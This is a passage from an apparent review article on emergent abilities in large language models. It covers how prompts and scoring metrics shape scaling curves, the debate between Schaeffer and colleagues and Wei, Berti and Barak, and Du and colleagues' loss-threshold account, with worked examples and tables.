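Better prompts helped on most of the tasks, but not reliably. Wei, Kim and colleagues gave each question a different, randomly chosen example that showed the answer but no reasoning steps. This removed the downward trend from all four tasks that had kept getting worse with size. On one of the four, which asks models to break a repeating pattern, PaLM 540B scored 24.4% with random examples but 0.2% when every question came with the same example. Adding reasoning steps to that same example raised the score to 52.2%. On a task about rounding to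 significant figures, however, adding steps lowered the same model's score from 72.8% to 32.5%.

The scoring changed along with the prompt in these comparisons. For direct answers, the testers compared the probabilities of the listed options. For chain-of-thought prompts, they checked whether the model's written answer was an exact match. Some of the change in results may therefore come from the scoring. The scoring is unlikely to explain the gain on Negation QA, where accuracy rose by 27 points for PaLM 540B even though exact match is the stricter method there.

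### Opposite trends that cancel out

If accuracy can fall on some questions while it rises on others, the average may not move at all. Wu and Lo (2024), in *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, argue that this is why some multiple-choice tasks stay flat and then jump. They tested 56 models on the 14,042 questions of MMLU, and scored each answer by

−(p − 1)²,

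where p is the probability of the correct option as a share of the probability given to all the options. A perfect score is 0. A model that gives the correct option a probability of 0.44 gets −0.31, and one that gives it 0.18 gets −0.67.

Wu and Lo then sorted the questions into ten groups by their average score across all the models below the size at which accuracy starts to rise sharply. On the hardest questions, performance got worse with scale before it improved. On the easiest, it improved, got worse and then improved again. They found similar patterns, to different degrees, in five BIG-Bench tasks, including arithmetic and questions in Persian.

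An invented example shows how the trends can cancel. Suppose that half of a four-way test consists of easy questions and half of hard ones, and that each model has ten times the training compute of the last:

| Model | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy questions | 30% | 38% | 34% | 50% | 70% |
| Hard questions | 20% | 12% | 16% | 22% | 40% |
| Whole test | 25% | 25% | 25% | 36% | 55% |

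Accuracy on the whole test stays at chance for the first three models and then jumps, although accuracy on each half changes from each model to the next. The jump begins when accuracy rises on both halves together.

Wu and Lo attribute the models' performance on the hard questions to distractors. One question asks in which direction heat doesn't flow, according to the second law of thermodynamics. The correct answer is from cold to hot without external energy, but small models gave this option the lowest probability. They gave higher probability to options including the one that would be correct if "doesn't" were removed from the question. For the easy questions, Wu and Lo point to double descent, a pattern in which a network's errors on new data fall with size, rise as the network becomes just large enough to fit the noise in its training data, and then fall again. The similar shape suggests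 a link, but they offer no direct evidence that overfitting causes the dip.

Wu and Lo's definition of difficulty leaves room for another explanation. A question counts as easy if small models give the correct option a high probability, which can happen because they know the answer or because a shared bias happens to favour it. If models developed a preference for option A as they grew and later lost it, performance would rise and then fall on questions whose answer is A, and do the opposite on the rest. Wu and Lo print one easy question, whose answer is A, and one hard question, whose answer is D. Small models gave D the lowest probability in both. Two questions are weak evidence, but shuffling the options would be a simple way to check for such a bias. Under either explanation, the models' answers could change with size while the average score stayed flat.

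### Is it all in-context learning?

Lu and colleagues (2023) argued that most supposed emergent abilities are one ability, in-context learning, combined with memory and knowledge of language. In-context learning means picking up a task from examples in the prompt. *Neither Stochastic Parroting nor AGI* (Bonial, Torgbi and Tayyar Madabushi, 2025) gives the example "1 + 3 = 5; 7 + 12 = 20; 8 + 3 =". A base version of Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters completed it with 12, following the pattern of the first two sums, which are each one too large.

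Lu and colleagues tested the GPT-3, T5, LLaMA and Falcon families on 22 tasks. Berti and colleagues report that without examples in the prompt, the models did only slightly better than guessing on all but two. The exceptions were Hindu Knowledge, which depends on memory, and Nonsense Word Grammar, which tests a sense of linguistic form. Lu and colleagues concluded that doing well on these two tasks is not evidence of reasoning.

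Models trained to follow instructions can solve many more tasks without examples. Lu and colleagues suggest that this training lets an instruction do what examples do for a base model. In about 1,000 experiments, the tasks that instruction-tuned models solved without examples overlapped heavily with those that models solved through in-context learning. This overlap supports their explanation, but it would also appear if models gained the abilities in pretraining and examples and instructions were two ways of eliciting them.

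The main objection is that in-context learning grows with scale. Bonial and colleagues, including Tayyar Madabushi, who also worked on the earlier study, accept this. They describe emergent abilities as the result of in-context learning becoming powerful enough for one task after another as models grow. They also cite Niu and colleagues (2025), who found that in-context learning in the Pythia models strengthened with both model size and the amount of training. On this account, scale still produces the jumps, but by improving one general ability rather than dozens of separate ones. The finding also does not contradict the 2022 catalogue, in which most abilities were tested with examples in the prompt.

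Bonial and colleagues go further and argue that base models can do such tasks only when given examples. Wang and Zhou's results count against this, because CoT-decoding got correct chains of thought from base models without any examples. Another objection, from Berti and colleagues, is that the study is out of date, since later models do far better on mathematics and programming. That is true, but developers trained those models heavily on instructions and solved problems, so the models' scores don't show what pretraining alone would have produced.

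### Scale with the prompt held fixed

Because the prompt has such a large effect, the role of scale is clearest when every model gets the same prompt. Sun and Wang (2025), whose work Berti and colleagues summarise, used two snapshots of a public leaderboard that runs the same tests on open models. The snapshots covered 1,186 and 4,569 models and 12 benchmarks. Size had a significant effect on all 12 benchmarks, but none showed a sharp jump. Gains levelled off at about 7 billion parameters on the easier tests and about 84 billion on the harder ones, and performance then declined on three of the harder tests.

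Because these curves combine many model families, they would rise gradually even if each family's scores jumped at a different size. The apparent decline among the largest models might also reflect their age or training.

A newer model can also beat a larger, older one on the same prompt. Steele and Katz (2026), in *Scaling Trends for Multi-Hop Contextual Reasoning in Mid-Scale Language Models*, gave models documents about invented people and up to 50 guesses at a password built from facts in different places, such as a relative's name and birth year. With a chain-of-thought prompt, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters succeeded in 5 of 15 trials and Llama 2 with 13 billion succeeded in 1, a difference that could easily be luck. When three copies of the same model divided up the work and could learn from failed guesses, Llama 3 succeeded in 12 of 15 trials and Llama 2 in 3, which is much less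 likely to be luck. Both models found over 80% of the relevant facts, so the older one mainly had trouble combining them.

BIG-Bench Extra Hard allows a better comparison because Kazemi and colleagues used it to test three sizes of Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google. The table also includes OpenAI's o3-mini, a model trained to reason at length, run at its high setting.

| Task | Chance | 4 billion | 12 billion | 27 billion | o3-mini |
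|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculating with dates and times | 0.5% | 9.5% | 23.5% | 46.5% | 76.5% |
| Recommending films | 10.0% | 35.0% | 44.5% | 55.0% | 84.0% |
| Counting objects in a long list | 0% | 0% | 0.5% | 0% | 90.0% |
| Finding meeting times in several calendars | 0% | 1.0% | 0% | 1.5% | 68.5% |
| Repairing and querying a damaged table | 0% | 0.5% | 0% | 0% | 59.5% |

Gemma's accuracy rises with each increase in size on the first two tasks but stays flat on the other three, although o3-mini solves most of the questions in those three. These tasks need long, careful working, and Kazemi and colleagues found that models scoring below chance had mostly exceeded the length they could handle and started producing nonsense before giving an answer. OpenAI has not published o3-mini's size, so its lead can't be attributed to scale alone or training alone.

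However, training a model to reason at length doesn't raise scores on every flat task. DeepSeek-R1, which also had this training and is far larger than any of the Gemma models, scored 76.5% on counting objects but 0% on finding meeting times.

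## Multi-digit arithmetic and the argument that emergence comes from the metric

Unlike a new prompt, a new scoring rule changes the graph but not the model's answers. Schaeffer and colleagues argue that many reported jumps come from the scoring rule. Their argument is strong for sums with long answers, but it is harder to apply to year parity, where the answer is a single word.

### From a smooth loss to a sudden rise

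The argument begins with the loss. Suppose that a model's loss on the tokens of an answer falls as a power law in its number of parameters, N:

loss(N) = (c / N)^a,

where c and a are positive constants. Schaeffer and colleagues use this formula only for illustration, and any smooth fall would do. The loss on a token is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct token, so

p(N) = exp(−(c / N)^a),

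which rises smoothly towards 1. Now suppose that the answer has L tokens, that the model has the same probability p of getting each one right, and that a mistake on one makes a mistake on another no more or less likely. The chance of an exact match is then

exact match ≈ p^L.

The average number of wrong tokens is L × (1 − p), which falls in a straight line as p rises. For a five-digit answer, counting each digit as a token, the two scores compare as follows:

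| Chance of getting each digit right (p) | 50% | 70% | 90% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss per digit | 0.69 | 0.36 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Exact match | 3% | 17% | 59% | 95% |
| Average number of wrong digits | 2.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.05 |

Raising per-digit accuracy from 50% to 70% removes one wrong digit on average and adds 14 points to exact match. Raising it from 70% to 90% also removes one wrong digit on average, but adds 42 points. Below 50%, exact match barely changes. Improving per-digit accuracy from 10%, which is blind guessing, to 40% raises exact match from 0.001% to 1%.

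The usual way of scoring multiple-choice questions can also hide progress, because it gives full marks if the correct option has the highest probability and nothing otherwise. On a question with two options, a model that raises the probability of the correct one from 20% to 49% still scores nothing, but at 51% it gets full marks. Schaeffer and colleagues recommend the Brier score, which on such a question is the squared difference between 1 and the probability of the correct option. It would fall from 0.64 to 0.26 and then to 0.24, without a jump between 49% and 51%.

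Small tests make the flat part of a curve look flatter. A test with 100 problems can only measure accuracy in steps of one percentage point. By the formula, a model that gets 30% of digits right will get 0.24% of five-digit answers right, so it will score zero on such a test 78% of the time. A tester would need about 1,200 problems to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one correct answer. Schaeffer and colleagues also blame apparent emergence on the gaps in size between the largest models. The GPT-3 models they tested had 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters, so the last step was a 26-fold increase.

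### Does the probability really rise smoothly?

The weakest premise is that loss on the answer falls smoothly because loss on text in general does. With the exponent of 0.076 that Kaplan and colleagues found for general text, a model would need about 10²⁴ times as many parameters to go from 50% to 99% accuracy per digit. For that to happen between 1 and 100 billion parameters, the exponent would have to be about 0.92, twelve times as large. Even if the metric creates the sharp bend in the curve, models must be improving at arithmetic far faster than at predicting text in general. A smooth average loss can't show whether that improvement is smooth, so researchers have to measure the improvement in arithmetic directly.

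The metric doesn't explain every sudden improvement. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* tracked the probability of a single correct token as Pythia models with 14 million to 410 million parameters trained. In one task, the prompt counts from 1 to 9, starts again and stops at 8, so the correct next token is "9". The probability of "9" stayed very small for a long time, then jumped between two saved snapshots. Neither exact-match scoring nor answer length can explain the jump, because the measure was the continuous probability of a single token. But the paper followed individual prompts through training, and an average over many prompts, or a comparison of finished models of different sizes, could look much smoother.

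### When digits do not fail independently

Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that the independence assumption is false and use it as an approximation. How much this matters depends on how the errors are related.

Errors may cluster in the same answers. Suppose a model adds perfectly on half of the problems and guesses every digit on the rest. It gets 55% of digits right, so the formula predicts an exact match of 5%, but the actual figure is 50%. In this case exact match misses very little of what the model can do, and if it jumped, the share of correct digits would jump too.

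One digit may also be much harder than the others. If a model gets four digits right 95% of the time and the fifth 10% of the time, its average is 78%, and the formula predicts an exact-match rate of 29%, but the actual rate is 8%. The exact-match rate will stay low until the model learns the hard digit, however well it does on the rest.

The digits of a product vary widely in how hard they are for language models to predict. *Language Models Do Hard Arithmetic Tasks Easily* (2024) reports that two Llama 2 models, asked for 592 × 392 (232,064), confidently gave the correct first digit but failed on the last, even though the last digit requires only 2 × 2. In models trained on multiplication, *Language Models are Symbolic Learners in Arithmetic* (2024) found that the digits at both ends were easy and the middle ones hard. In 48 × 39 = 1,872, for example, the final 2 depends only on 8 × 9,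 while the 7 depends on 8 × 3, 4 × 9 and the carry from 8 × 9.

The best test of independence comes from long addition. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) asked leading models from 2025 to add pairs of random numbers with up to 100 digits each and write only the answer. They set 100 problems at every length. Two kinds of mistake accounted for 87.9% of Claude Opus 4.1's errors, 62.9% of GPT-5's and 92.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's.

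One was the close carry, where a column adds up to 9 or 10. At 9 a model may carry a 1 that it shouldn't, and at 10 it may fail to carry. Bie and colleagues found that these errors were largely independent of one another, so a model gets a sum with n close carries right with probability (1 − q)^n, where q is the chance of an error at each one. This is Schaeffer and colleagues' formula, except that the exponent is the number of close carries instead of the number of digits. In random sums about one column in five is a close carry, so a 50-digit addition has roughly ten.

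The other kind of mistake was misalignment, in which the model adds the numbers as though one were shifted by one or more places. A single misalignment makes nearly all the digits of the answer wrong, so the digit errors are not at all independent, and counting them doesn't give a gradual measure of progress. For sums of numbers with 40 to 80 digits, most models' wrong answers fell into two groups, one with a few wrong digits, mostly from close carries, and one with many, mostly from misalignment.

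Misalignment also seems to depend on how a model divides numbers into tokens. GPT-5 tokenizes digits in groups of three, and it did better when the numbers' length was a multiple of three. Grouping also affects the formula, because a five-digit answer then takes only two tokens, which makes the curve bend less. If each token has a 90% chance of being right, exact match is 81%, compared with 59% for five separate digits.

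### Rescoring GPT-3

Schaeffer and colleagues tested their explanation on two tasks where GPT-3 had seemed to show emergence: multiplying two two-digit numbers and adding two four-digit numbers. Each prompt included two solved examples. When they scored by exact match, accuracy on four- and five-digit answers stayed near zero for the smaller models and rose sharply for the largest. They then scored the same answers by token edit distance, the number of tokens one would have to insert, delete or replace to correct the answer. This distance fell steadily as the models grew and rose roughly in proportion to the length of the answer.

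They also generated more test problems and scored the models by exact match again. On the larger tests, every model scored above chance, including those that had appeared unable to do the task. Accuracy fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer, as p^L predicts. This is reasonable evidence that the approximation works for GPT-3, even though the assumption behind it is false.

An earlier set of GPT-3 results allows a rough check. Berti and colleagues cite three-digit addition as a striking example of a jump, with accuracies of 1%, 8% and 80% at three model sizes. Treating each answer as three independent digits and taking the cube root gives the share of digits that the model must have got right:

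| Parameters | 6 billion | 13 billion | 175 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 1% | 8% | 80% |
| Implied share of correct digits | 22% | 43% | 93% |

The implied share rises by 21 points over the first doubling or so in size and by 50 points over the next four doublings, with no sign of a sudden change at the largest size. The improvement is still large, from not much better than guessing to nearly perfect. Because the bottom row is calculated from exact match, it shows only that a smooth rise could have produced the jump.

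### Metrics in BIG-Bench

Outside testers had access to GPT-3 but not to several other models with reported jumps, so Schaeffer and colleagues turned to published results from BIG-Bench. They argue that if a jump on a task comes from the model itself, it should appear under every reasonable metric.

They looked for jumps with a formula devised by the makers of BIG-Bench, who called the result "breakthroughness", as *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) explains:

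emergence score = (highest result − lowest result) / typical step between neighbouring model sizes.

The typical step is the square root of the median squared step. A curve that is flat except for one large jump scores high because its typical step is tiny. The score is negative if the highest result comes from a smaller model than the lowest. At most five of the 39 metrics in BIG-Bench showed possible emergence. A second count, based on labels Jason Wei assigned by hand, found emergence under four metrics. Two of them, exact match and the all-or-nothing multiple-choice score, accounted for more than 92% of the labelled cases.

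Schaeffer and colleagues then plotted LaMDA's Brier score on tasks where its multiple-choice score had jumped, and the jumps disappeared. Berti and colleagues count three such tasks, because a fourth, on Swahili proverbs, hadn't really shown a jump under the original score either.

The rescored LaMDA results are better evidence than the count of metrics. Many of the 39 metrics are specialized, and five measure gender bias or gender stereotypes, so they wouldn't be expected to show a sudden gain in reasoning. The 92% figure is also hard to interpret without knowing what share of all BIG-Bench results used these two metrics. If most results used them, most of the jumps would appear under them whatever the cause.

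Schaeffer and colleagues also warn that some jumps may be due to chance. BIG-Bench has at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics per task and about ten model families. They estimate around a million combinations, though these figures multiply to about 88,000. Either number is large enough for chance to produce some curves that look like emergence.

### Creating jumps in vision models

In the last test, Schaeffer and colleagues reversed the procedure and tried to produce sudden abilities by changing the metric. They used vision models, in which researchers had not reported such abilities.

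"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" reports experiments with small autoencoders, networks that compress an image and then reconstruct it, trained on photographs. The average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When a reconstruction counted as a success only if its error was below a fixed cut-off, the success rate for certain cut-offs stayed near zero and then rose suddenly. Networks that recognise handwritten characters gave a similar result. Their accuracy on single characters improved gradually with size, but when a network had to classify every character in a set correctly to earn any credit, its curve resembled the published jumps in language models.

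This clearly shows that a metric can create a jump where the underlying change is gradual. It doesn't show that the jumps in language models arose this way. The rescored answers from GPT-3 and LaMDA are more relevant to that question.

### How much the paper claims

Schaeffer and colleagues write that some previously claimed emergent abilities appear to be mirages, but they allow that others may be real and abrupt. Schaeffer was less cautious in an interview for Stanford HAI's *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* (2023), saying that the mirage exists only because of the choice of metric, and that if human-level AI emerges, people should be able to see it coming. The experiments support the paper's more cautious claim. They cover two arithmetic tasks, a few LaMDA tasks and some vision models, which is far too little to establish that every change in ability will be gradual or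 foreseeable.

### Wei: only the exact answer matters

Wei accepts that some jumps vanish under softer metrics, but doubts that this makes the jumps less important. Someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38. An answer of 37 may be closer than −2.591, but it is no more useful, and any rule for giving it partial credit would be arbitrary.

Speaking for Schaeffer and colleagues in a 2024 interview, Miranda replied that schools don't mark arithmetic as all or nothing. A pupil who forgets to carry a 1 still gets some credit, because one slip doesn't mean they can't do maths. Miranda asked only that people who use exact match expect it to produce sharp curves.

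Wei has a point about arbitrariness. Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026), in *Close enough?*, had small open models answer 16,991 multiplication problems directly. When Qwen3.5-2B got the tens digit wrong, the digit it wrote still had the correct parity 92.7% of the time, compared with 44.4% for random wrong digits. Its wrong answers were off by only 1.1% on average. Edit distance gives no credit for correct parity or numerical closeness, while a score based on closeness would give these answers a lot of credit. The Llama and Gemma models they tested did not tend to preserve parity, so different rules for partial credit could rank the models differently.

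Wei and Schaeffer are mostly answering different questions. Exact match is the right score for deciding whether to trust a model with sums, but a poor one for finding out whether something changed suddenly inside the model. For that, even a somewhat arbitrary gradual score is useful if it tracks the errors. On either view, five-digit addition is still an emergent ability by the one-sentence definition of 2022.

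Wei's other argument, that some curves still jump under softer metrics, is harder to answer. On a BIG-Bench task of converting text to and from the International Phonetic Alphabet, the loss has a large kink, and on other tasks several partial-credit scores rise at the same model size as the strict ones. *Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence* (2026) proposes this test, treating a break in a continuous score as evidence of a real break in the ability.

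However, partial-credit scores aren't always smooth. Berti and colleagues cite a jump in French-to-English translation under BLEU, a metric that compares a translation with a reference by counting the runs of words they share. Schaeffer and colleagues had pointed out that standard BLEU gives zero if the two share no run of four words, so even a perfect three-word translation scores zero. The metric could therefore explain the jump in BLEU, but all-or-nothing scoring can't explain the kink in the loss. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported cases of emergence but not all. Jumps on exam questions have also remained after a change to continuous metrics.

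### Berti and colleagues: the rescored curves still jump

Berti and colleagues re-examined the GPT-3 graphs and found them less smooth than Schaeffer and colleagues had described. The edit-distance curves are irregular for several answer lengths. The graph from the larger test sets also has a logarithmic vertical axis, on which a rise from 10% to 100% takes up the same space as one from 0.1% to 1%. On a linear axis, accuracy on the longer answers still rises sharply at the largest model.

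Schaeffer and colleagues would accept that last point, since their formula predicts a steep rise on an ordinary axis. A logarithmic axis is a sensible choice for checking the formula, because it makes very low accuracies visible and turns p^L into L times log p. The complaint about irregular curves is stronger. Schaeffer and colleagues say that the results match their model "qualitatively", but they give no statistical test of the fit. With only four model sizes and a 26-fold gap before the largest, no such test could have distinguished a smooth curve from one with a break. Testing too few models can hide a real jump as well as make a smooth rise look like one.

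Berti and colleagues also argue that edit distance is a bad measure of arithmetic. The sum 4237 + 5487 is 9724, and a model that answers 2724 has one wrong digit but is off by 7,000. A model that writes 9999 for 10000 is off by only 1, yet correcting it takes five edits. This is not a serious problem for Schaeffer and colleagues, because they used edit distance to track errors per token, not to measure how well GPT-3 understands addition. It tracks those errors fairly well, except after mistakes such as misalignment.

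The remaining dispute is over the emergence score. Berti and colleagues report that Schaeffer and colleagues required a score above 100, and suggest that anything from 20 to 100 might also count. They give the example of four models that score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%. The steps are 5, 10 and 70 points, with a median of 10, so the emergence score is only 85 / 10 = 8.5, despite the jump from 20% to 90%. But Schaeffer and colleagues don't state a cut-off of 100, and 8.5 is also below the range Berti and colleagues suggest. The example is therefore an argument against the score itself, which works badly when there are only a few models.

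The score is also sensitive to noise. Six models with accuracies of 25%, 26%, 25%, 26%, 25% and 90% have an emergence score of 65. If the second and fourth had scored 30% by luck, the emergence score would be 13, even though the jump at the end would be the same. The formula can therefore miss a real jump when the test is small. Schaeffer and colleagues treat a high score only as a sign of possible emergence, so they repeated the count with Wei's labels. The result was almost the same, so their conclusion about metrics doesn't depend much on the formula.

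### Barak: tasks with many steps have real thresholds

In *Emergent abilities and grokking*, a post on the blog Windows on Theory, the computer scientist Boaz Barak compares a language model to an athlete learning to jump a one-metre hurdle. The athlete jumps steadily higher with training, but the chance of clearing the hurdle stays near zero and then rises quickly. Barak accepts that Schaeffer and colleagues have explained the shape of the curve, but someone who needs to clear the hurdle still gains nothing from almost clearing it.

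Reasoning tasks often require many steps in a row, and one wrong step can spoil everything after it. If a solution has 20 steps and a model gets each one right 90% of the time, it will finish correctly about 12% of the time. At 99% per step, that rises to about 82%. Schaeffer and colleagues use this calculation to argue that apparent jumps in ability come from the metric, while Barak uses it to argue that we should expect jumps in useful abilities.

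One reply is that such a threshold should be predictable, because anyone who knows the number of steps and how quickly each becomes more reliable can calculate when the whole task will become feasible. Barak answers that people often don't know how to divide a task into steps until they have solved it. This is much truer of a research problem than of addition, where the steps are known and Schaeffer and colleagues' argument works best.

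The calculation can also make the threshold look too severe. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) argues that errors are concentrated in a few key tokens and that models often correct themselves mid-answer. If so, the chance of success falls more slowly with length than p^L. A model that checks its work can recover from a bad step, which a model giving a direct answer can't do.

Barak also describes an experiment, from earlier work with colleagues, in which a network learned to tell whether a hidden selection of its input bits contained an odd number of 1s. Its error rate and its loss, which is a continuous score, both dropped suddenly, although the weights on the relevant bits had been growing gradually. So gradual change inside a network can produce a sudden change in its outputs, even when the score is continuous.

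### One-word answers and year parity

On year parity, a direct answer depends on one word. With L = 1, p^L is p, so the length of the answer can't have flattened PaLM 2's results. Miranda notes that even with one token, accuracy is an exponential function of the loss and can bend upwards, but that would not keep accuracy at 50% across a range of model sizes.

The all-or-nothing score could still hide progress, because greedy decoding ignores how close the two words were. In this invented example, half of the people were born in odd years and the models favour the word "odd":

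| Model | Probability of "odd" for odd years | Probability of "odd" for even years | Average probability of the right word | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 60% | 60% | 50% | 50% |
| Medium | 75% | 52% | 61.5% | 50% |
| Large | 85% | 40% | 72.5% | 100% |

The medium model has begun to distinguish the two groups, but it still answers "odd" every time, so its accuracy is the same as the small model's. The ability then seems to appear all at once in the large model.

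For this to happen, the models must lean the same way on nearly every name. If they leaned towards "odd" for some people and "even" for others, by varying amounts, a little extra knowledge would change the answers in the closest cases first, and accuracy would rise gradually. A simple check would be to measure the share of names for which each model answered "odd". In the Nicolas Cage example, PaLM 2 Large's direct answers were split between the two words depending on how the reply began. That doesn't look like a fixed preference, but it is only one name.

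A better check would use the probabilities of the wrong options as well as the right one. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) tracked how the probability of the correct answer on multiple-choice tests changes as training compute increases. On ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, the log-probability of the correct answer had a correlation with compute above 0.75 for about 90% of questions. When they expressed the probability as a share of the total for the listed options, only about 40% of questions had a correlation that high.

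This is because the wrong options tend to become more probable too. This happened with LaMDA, and *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales* (2022) reports a similar pattern on six BIG-Bench tasks with sudden jumps. A larger model may learn that "even" and "odd" are both likely replies without getting better at choosing between them. Schaeffer and colleagues found in the later study that switching to the Brier score doesn't solve this, because the score also depends on the probabilities of the wrong options. For year parity, the useful measure would be the probability of the right word divided by the combined probability of both words, for each name and model size.

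The resolution limit applies here too, because 100 names are too few for the greedy results to rule out a small improvement or decline with size. A tester would need about 400 names for an 80% chance of distinguishing a true accuracy of 57% from guessing, and several thousand to detect a three-point difference between two models tested on separate sets of names.

Some evidence counts against a large hidden improvement. Balesni and colleagues found no hidden progress in the loss of models that failed to combine newly taught facts, though that was a different task. CoT-decoding provides more direct evidence. Wang and Zhou also scored those answers as right or wrong, and accuracy still rose steeply as PaLM 2 grew. All-or-nothing scoring didn't hide the improvement when the models could write the year first, so it is unlikely to be the main reason their direct answers stayed flat.

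## Exam questions and the claim that abilities appear at a loss threshold

Multiple-choice exams, like year parity, have answers only one token long. On two such exams, partial credit did not remove the bend in the curve. Du, Zeng and colleagues (*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, 2024) compared models by their pretraining loss instead of their size. On exams and maths word problems, models of three sizes stayed at chance until their loss fell to about 2.2, then began to improve. This is good evidence that loss is a better guide than size to what a base model can do, provided the models learn from the same text. But figures from OpenAI and Anthropic in late 2026 show that ability can rise a lot while the loss hardly changes.

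### Models of different sizes on one curve

Size is a poor measure of how much a model has learned. LLaMA-13B, an open model from Meta, beat GPT-3 on MMLU with about a thirteenth of the parameters and less training compute, because Meta trained it on more and better-filtered text. Loss reflects both a model's size and the amount of text it was trained on.

Du and colleagues, at Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University, trained their own models so that they could keep everything else the same. All the models used the same mixture of English and Chinese text, the same tokenizer and a design close to LLaMA's. They trained the three main models, with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters, on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens each. They saved a snapshot roughly every 43 billion tokens and tested the snapshots on six kinds of task, each in both languages.

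| Task | English test | Chinese test | Scores as the loss fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalling facts | TriviaQA | NLPCC-KBQA | Rose from the start |
| Choosing what happens next | HellaSwag | ClozeT | Rose from the start |
| Questions about a given article | RACE | C3 | Rose from the start |
| Working out what a pronoun refers to | WinoGrande | CLUEWSC | Rose from the start |
| School and professional exams | MMLU | C-Eval | At chance until about 2.2 |
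| Maths word problems, with a chain of thought | GSM8K | GSM8K in translation | At chance until about 2.2 |

A loss of 2.2 means that the model gave the actual next token a probability of about 11% on average (using the geometric mean). When Du and colleagues plotted scores against loss, the points for the three model sizes fell on the same curve. A small model trained for a long time scored about as well as a large model trained for a short time if their losses were equal.

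They then trained 28 more models from scratch, with 300 million to 6 billion parameters and 33 to 500 billion tokens. Their results also fell on shared curves, but all stayed close to chance on the exams and the maths problems. The evidence for the threshold therefore comes from only three training runs. A coincidence is still unlikely, because a larger model reaches a given loss after fewer tokens, so the three runs would have passed a loss of 2.2 at different points in training.

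Du and colleagues also took losses and scores for four LLaMA models from graphs that Meta had published. Most of the points again lay on one curve, but the largest model did worse than the others early in its training. That check covered question answering and commonsense reasoning, where scores rise steadily, so it supports the shared curve but doesn't test the threshold.

It is less clear why these four tests have a threshold. RACE also uses multiple-choice questions with solved examples in the prompt, and scores on it rose from the start, so the format isn't the reason. Du and colleagues suggest that the exams and maths problems are harder. A RACE question comes with an article that contains the answer, whereas MMLU relies on what the model already knows. But recall can't be the whole difficulty, because TriviaQA also depends on recall and scores on it improved steadily. As with year parity,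 models may have got better at recalling facts before they could make much use of them, though Du and colleagues didn't test this.

### From a loss threshold to a size threshold

On the strength of these results, Du and colleagues redefine an emergent ability as one that is absent in models with higher pretraining loss and present in models with lower loss. They also write it as a formula. If guessing counts as a score of 0, then at loss L

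score = f(L) if L < η, and 0 otherwise,

where η is the threshold and f rises as the loss falls. The formula is stricter than the sentence. TriviaQA would pass the sentence, because models with a high enough loss can't answer its questions and models with a lower loss can. It wouldn't fit the formula, which requires scores to stay at chance all the way down to η.

A loss threshold implies a size threshold. With a fixed amount of training text, the loss of a model with N parameters is roughly

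L(N) = L∞ + (N₀ / N)^α,

where L∞ is the floor that the loss approaches as models grow, and N₀ and α are constants. Setting L(N) equal to η gives the smallest model that can have the ability:

N = N₀ × (η − L∞)^(−1/α).

Suppose, using invented values, that N₀ is 1 billion, α is 0.3 and the floor is 1.8. A model then needs about 21 billion parameters to reach a loss of 2.2. If more training text lowers the floor to 1.7, about 10 billion parameters are enough. An ability that appears at that loss would therefore appear at different sizes in different model families. That could explain why PaLM with 62 billion parameters beat chance on BIG-Bench tasks where GPT-3 with 175 billion did not.

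Nobody can confirm this by looking up the two models' losses, because the loss depends on the text and on how the tokenizer divides it. Du and colleagues acknowledge that this dependence is the main disadvantage of their definition. Their figure of 2.2 applies to their own mixture of text. To compare different model families, they suggest measuring loss on a shared public text and correcting for the tokenizer.

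On this account, a task is flat when its threshold lies below the loss of the best model tested. PaLM 2's flat line on year parity would mean that even the Large model hadn't reached the threshold for answering directly. Such a result can't contradict the definition, which also can't be used to predict when the line will rise unless the threshold is already known.

### Three ways to score one exam

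Schaeffer and colleagues had argued that jumps come from all-or-nothing scores. To test this, Du and colleagues scored their snapshots on MMLU and C-Eval in three ways: by accuracy, by the probability of the correct option and by the Brier score. For one question, the Brier score is

Σ (y − p)²,

summed over the options, where p is the probability the model gives to an option and y is 1 for the correct option and 0 for the others. The score for a test is the average over its questions. A perfect score is 0, and the worst is 2. With only two options, this version is twice the squared difference described earlier for Schaeffer and colleagues.

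Take a question with four options, of which B is correct:

| Model | A | B (correct) | C | D | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident and wrong | 70% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 1.32 |
| No preference | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 0.75 |
| Leaning towards B | 30% | 40% | 20% | 10% | 0.50 |
| Nearly sure of B | 5% | 85% | 5% | 5% | 0.03 |

The third row, for example, is 0.3² + (1 − 0.4)² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.50.

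All three scores became better than chance at about the same loss, but the Brier score had already been improving before that. Du and colleagues point out that this early improvement doesn't require any knowledge of the answers. Suppose a model ignores the questions and always gives option A 70% and each other option 10%. In MMLU and C-Eval the correct answers are spread evenly over the four options, so the model scores 0.12 on a quarter of the questions and 1.32 on the rest, an average of 1.02. If it instead gives every option 25%, its score improves to 0.75, the best possible without using the questions. Its accuracy and its average probability for the correct option stay at 25%.

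The probability of the correct option is the most useful of the three measures here. A fixed preference for one letter can't move its average away from 25%, and it shows small improvements that accuracy misses. It also stayed flat until the threshold, so all-or-nothing scoring can't have caused the flat stretch on these two exams.

This answers only part of the metric argument. Du and colleagues scored the maths problems by exact match alone, and one wrong step can make a whole solution wrong. So the flat stretch on GSM8K could still come from the scoring.

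A flat average can also hide changes on individual questions. Wu and Lo found that, as models grew, performance on MMLU's easy and hard questions moved in opposite directions before the overall score began to rise. Du and colleagues report only averages, so their models' performance on some questions may have been changing well before the loss reached 2.2, without raising the average score.

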